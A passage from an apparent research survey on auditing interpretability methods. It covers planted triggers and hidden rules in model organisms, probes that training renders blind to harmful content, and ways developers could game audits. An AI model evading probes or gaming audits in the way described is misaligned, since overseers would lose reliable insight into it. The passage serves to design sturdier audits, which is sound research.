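With $r = 0.5$, the labels are random and $p^*$ is 50%. The researchers then alter the images according to the new labels, for instance by adding a watermark to every positive image. A model with 95% accuracy must be using the watermark, because nothing else in the images predicts the label.

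They trained 100 bird classifiers this way with five kinds of alteration, and about 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. For those models, nearly all of the attribution should have gone to the altered area, but no method consistently put it there. SHAP did best. When the altered area covered 40% of the image, SHAP gave it 69% of the attribution on average, compared with 40% for a random map.

The area that an explanation can correctly highlight may be larger than it seems. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom. A model can recognize a negative image by the missing watermark at the top, so an explanation that highlights the empty top edge may be right. Zhou and colleagues therefore count as correct every area that any of the alterations could affect.

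Sippy, Bansal and Weld (2020), in *Data Staining*, change only the training labels. They pick two words at random and give every training review that contains them the same label, whatever the review says. Before testing any explanation, they check on new reviews that the model follows this rule at least 90% of the time. The score is the share of the two words that an explanation finds. On most of the black-box models, removing words one at a time to see which mattered most did at least as well as LIME and SHAP.

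Correlated words are a problem for this method because a model may learn to use another word that usually appears with the chosen one. Sippy and colleagues repeat the test with new words and average the results, so that an unlucky choice of word affects every explanation method equally. This works for comparing explanation methods on the same model, but it is less reliable for comparing an ordinary model with a mask-trained one, because masked training encourages a model to use substitutes for hidden words. Zhou and colleagues' random labels are safer for that comparison because they leave the model no substitute.

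He and colleagues continue training a finished model on inputs that contain a trigger, such as a small pattern that always goes with one label, and save copies of the model along the way. As the model becomes more confident in that label, a faithful explanation should highlight more of the trigger. In one example, the correlation between the model's confidence and the amount of the trigger highlighted was 0.98 for saliency and 0.61 for LIME. Because the test adds a feature that the model is learning to recognize, it avoids the unfamiliar gaps that an erasure test leaves in the input.

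A planted feature can settle the question in the invented example. The researcher inserts either "maple" or "cedar" into each training review, chosen by coin flip. Every review with "maple" gets a positive label, while reviews with "cedar" keep their original labels. The researcher then trains an ordinary classifier and a mask-trained one, and tests both on new reviews of mixed tone. On whole reviews, both classifiers have an average confidence in "positive" of 1.0 with "maple" and 0.6 with "cedar".

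Now the target is known. If a mask hides the planted word, a coin flip decided which word it was, so the average over whole reviews that fit the gap is (1.0 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.8. For reviews that contain "maple", a highlight on that word should therefore have a comprehensiveness of 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2. These invented results would distinguish repair from inflation:

| | Ordinary model | Mask-trained model |
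|---|---|---|
| Correct score | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Measured score if training repaired the test | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Measured score if training inflated it | 0.20 | 0.55 |

The researcher must choose the target before looking at the scores. Someone who wants to know the full effect of changing "maple" to "cedar" would set the target at 0.4 instead of 0.2. In this example the conclusion would be the same, because 0.20 is closer to either target than 0.05 is, and 0.55 is too high for both.

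None of these planted-feature studies compares an ordinary model with a mask-trained one, so this test has not yet settled the question with real data. Even if it did, the result would apply directly only to the planted word. A model might respond correctly when a mask hides "maple", which appears in half of its training reviews, but badly when it hides a rare word of praise.

### When planting changes the model

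Inserting a feature can also make a model unusually easy or hard to interpret. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 model organisms with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. The differences between their activations and those of the original models revealed the planted behavior even on apparently unrelated text. The paper concludes that these traces are artificially strong and recommends mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training. Szablewski and colleagues found that planted habits of equal strength can differ greatly in how easily tools find them.

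Planting a hidden rule in a model can also damage it. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) retested 80 published models that followed a hidden rule, such as one for when to buy a car. Their general conversation scored 86% as high as the original model's, and how natural their reasoning looked scored only 47%. Retraining on pairs of better and worse responses recovered much of the loss. The logit lens also tended to become more useful for finding the hidden rule in the models whose general abilities recovered most. A damaged model could therefore make an interpretability tool look worse than it is.

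They recommend checking that a model shows the behavior only when it should, that it has kept its knowledge and conversational ability, and that its reasoning and activations still resemble the original's. They advise against adding conversation data indiscriminately, since this lowered conversation quality in some models. This partly conflicts with the advice to mix in unrelated data. Their alternative is to average the planted model's weights with the original's:

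$$W = (1 - q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{planted}}$$

A lower $q$ gives a more natural model with a weaker behavior. In an audit of masked training, both copies should contain the same planted feature and pass the same checks, so that any damage that affects them equally largely cancels in the comparison.

### Refitted instruments

Some interpretability tools, such as activation probes, must be fitted to a model before use. A probe fitted before training may stop working afterward because the model has lost the information the probe detected or because the model now represents that information differently. To find out which, the auditor applies the old probe to the trained model and then fits a new one. If only the new probe detects harmful content, the old probe's clean result is inflated.

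The probe experiments described earlier used this design, and new linear probes still detected harm after training had driven a frozen probe's penalty to zero. The design also suits other fitted tools. Szablewski and colleagues used a Jacobian lens fitted to the base model on versions they had trained further, so a low score could mean either that a habit was hard to find or that the lens no longer suited the model. They also used the logit lens, which needs no fitting, but this is only a partial check because the two lenses are identical at the last layer.

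Refitting can also inflate a result. As with flexible mappings, the auditor should check whether the same kind of tool does equally well on an untrained model. A new probe also misses the same things as an old one of the same kind.

### Equal preparation

Another approach is to train every model on the test task before scoring it. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt developed this method in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025) to compare the abilities of language models whose developers had prepared them to different degrees. They do not consider such preparation cheating and think it is probably unavoidable.

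One study compared 56 models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Among models trained with the same amount of compute, those from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier ones. The study then fine-tuned every model on the same data for each kind of task. Both gaps shrank to about half a point, mainly because the older models improved much more.

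Next they tested the method on a known case of preparation. They fine-tuned one copy of each older model on the task data, which created gaps of 9 and 22 points between the copies. After they fine-tuned both copies further, the gaps shrank to less than a point. This is a good model for an interpretability audit because it shows that the method can remove an advantage the researchers created themselves.

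Another experiment separates the effect of familiarity with a format from that of memorizing questions. On two other benchmarks, newer models had no clear advantage when the test measured which answer they assigned the highest probability as a continuation, but they had a large advantage when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Average agreement between two benchmarks' model rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after equal preparation, where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) similarly made rankings more consistent with reinforcement learning at test time, which requires no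 separate training data.

These studies measured ability, but an auditor could adapt their method to interpretability by giving every classifier the same masked training before computing its erasure score. This would also meet Madsen and colleagues' requirement that the perturbations be in-distribution for the models. How much each model improves would be informative too, because a model that hardly improves may already have had masked training, though it may also have had little room to improve.

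Equal preparation corrects unfair rankings but not inflated scores. If masked training adds 0.24 of inflation to every model, the ranking may be right while every score is 0.24 too high. The audit's scores also apply to prepared copies rather than the models people use. Zhang and colleagues say they measure a model's potential, and they recommend testing the released model directly to measure its performance. This difference is especially important for written reasoning, because if every model practices admitting to hints, the test no longer shows which ones would have done so without practice.

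### Predicting behavior on new inputs

The most direct audit of transparency tests whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do. One group of readers sees some reviews with the classifier's verdicts and the real highlights, while another sees the same reviews and verdicts with random highlights. Both groups then predict the classifier's verdicts on new, unaltered reviews without highlights. The difference between the groups' accuracies measures the benefit of the explanation. If masked training doubles comprehensiveness but this difference stays the same, the increase in the score has not made the model easier for readers to predict.

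Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interpretability claims should predict future failures as well as describe past outputs. In their example, a model translates "doctor" into Spanish with a masculine article, and one of its neurons seems responsible. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could be responding to profession or gender. Both explanations perfectly predict the neuron's response to all similar sentences. Only a sentence about a woman doctor or a man in another job can distinguish them, so auditors should look for natural inputs on which rival explanations make different predictions.

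Programs can replace human readers. Wang and colleagues used Pando, a set of tests, with nine interpretability tools. In each test, an agent sees a model's decisions and a tool's output, tries to work out the model's hidden rule, and predicts decisions it has not seen. Using an agent is cheaper than recruiting people, and the design combines a prediction task with a planted feature, the hidden rule. But a program may use patterns in an explanation that no person would notice, so its success doesn't prove that people would understand the model better.

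Sun and colleagues did not include a user study, arguing that people can't judge faithfulness by inspection. Asking people to predict the model's decision avoids this problem, because their predictions can be checked against the actual decision.

Prediction audits have other weaknesses. Masked training may make a model's decisions more regular, which would help readers predict them even if the explanation is useless, as happened in some of Hase and Potts's experiments. The group with random highlights controls for this. A small benefit from explanations may also be hard to measure, because readers of film reviews can already guess most verdicts from the text. Auditors can use reviews that the classifier gets wrong, where guessing the correct verdict doesn't help, but these reviews may be unusual.

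### Making audits last

An audit stops working if developers can prepare for it. The designs differ in how easy that is and in how much access an outside auditor needs:

| Audit | What the auditor needs | How a developer could prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar perturbations | The model's outputs | Train on many kinds of perturbation |
| Random explanations | Outputs and explanations | Train on gaps that a particular explanation method chooses |
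| Planted features | The training method, or permission to fine-tune the model | Hard to do if the auditor picks new features each time |
| Refitted instruments | Activations and labeled examples | Train against probes that keep adapting |
| Equal preparation | The weights, or permission to fine-tune the model | Extra practice gives little advantage in the ranking |
| Predictions on new inputs | Outputs, explanations and readers | Make explanations reveal the verdict |

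Auditors can keep perturbations secret or change them each year, much as Koretz and Béguin suggest rotating audit questions in schools. A developer could respond by training on every perturbation it can think of, which would weaken the audit, although such broad training is less likely to teach a trick that works for only one kind of gap. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking a result, because they don't know how the auditor got it.

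Disclosure about training data helps outsiders judge whether a perturbation was unfamiliar to the model. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that outsiders can't measure the overlap between training and test data without access to the training data. Developers had released training data for only four of the 30 language models in the study and published overlap statistics for only five others.

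Developers can check in detail whether training data overlaps with test data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test problems, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings. Interpretability tests would require different disclosures, because an erasure score can rise even when the training data contains no test examples. Developers would have to report how they masked or altered inputs during training, how often they did so, and whether an attribution method chose what to mask. Developers of language models would also have to disclose hint tests and any rewards based on written reasoning or activations.

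Even a secret audit becomes less reliable if developers use its results to choose between models, because each score reveals a little about what scores well on the test. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for cheating by AI agents, lists repeated queries to the same held-out test as a source of information leakage and credits Dwork and colleagues with the analysis.

Choosing the model with the best audit score can inflate that score through random error alone. Suppose a developer audits 20 equally transparent models, and the audit's random errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of 20 such errors averages about 1.87 standard deviations, so the top model's score will be about 0.09 too high on average. With 100 models, the excess rises to about 0.13. Repeating the same audit on the top model may not reveal the excess if the error comes from the particular reviews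 in the test.

An outside auditor can reduce score inflation by limiting how many versions a developer may submit and by reporting only whether a model passed. The most reliable remedy is to hold back a second set of inputs, perturbations or planted features and use it once, after the developer has chosen the final model. If the result influences the next model, the auditor needs a new set.
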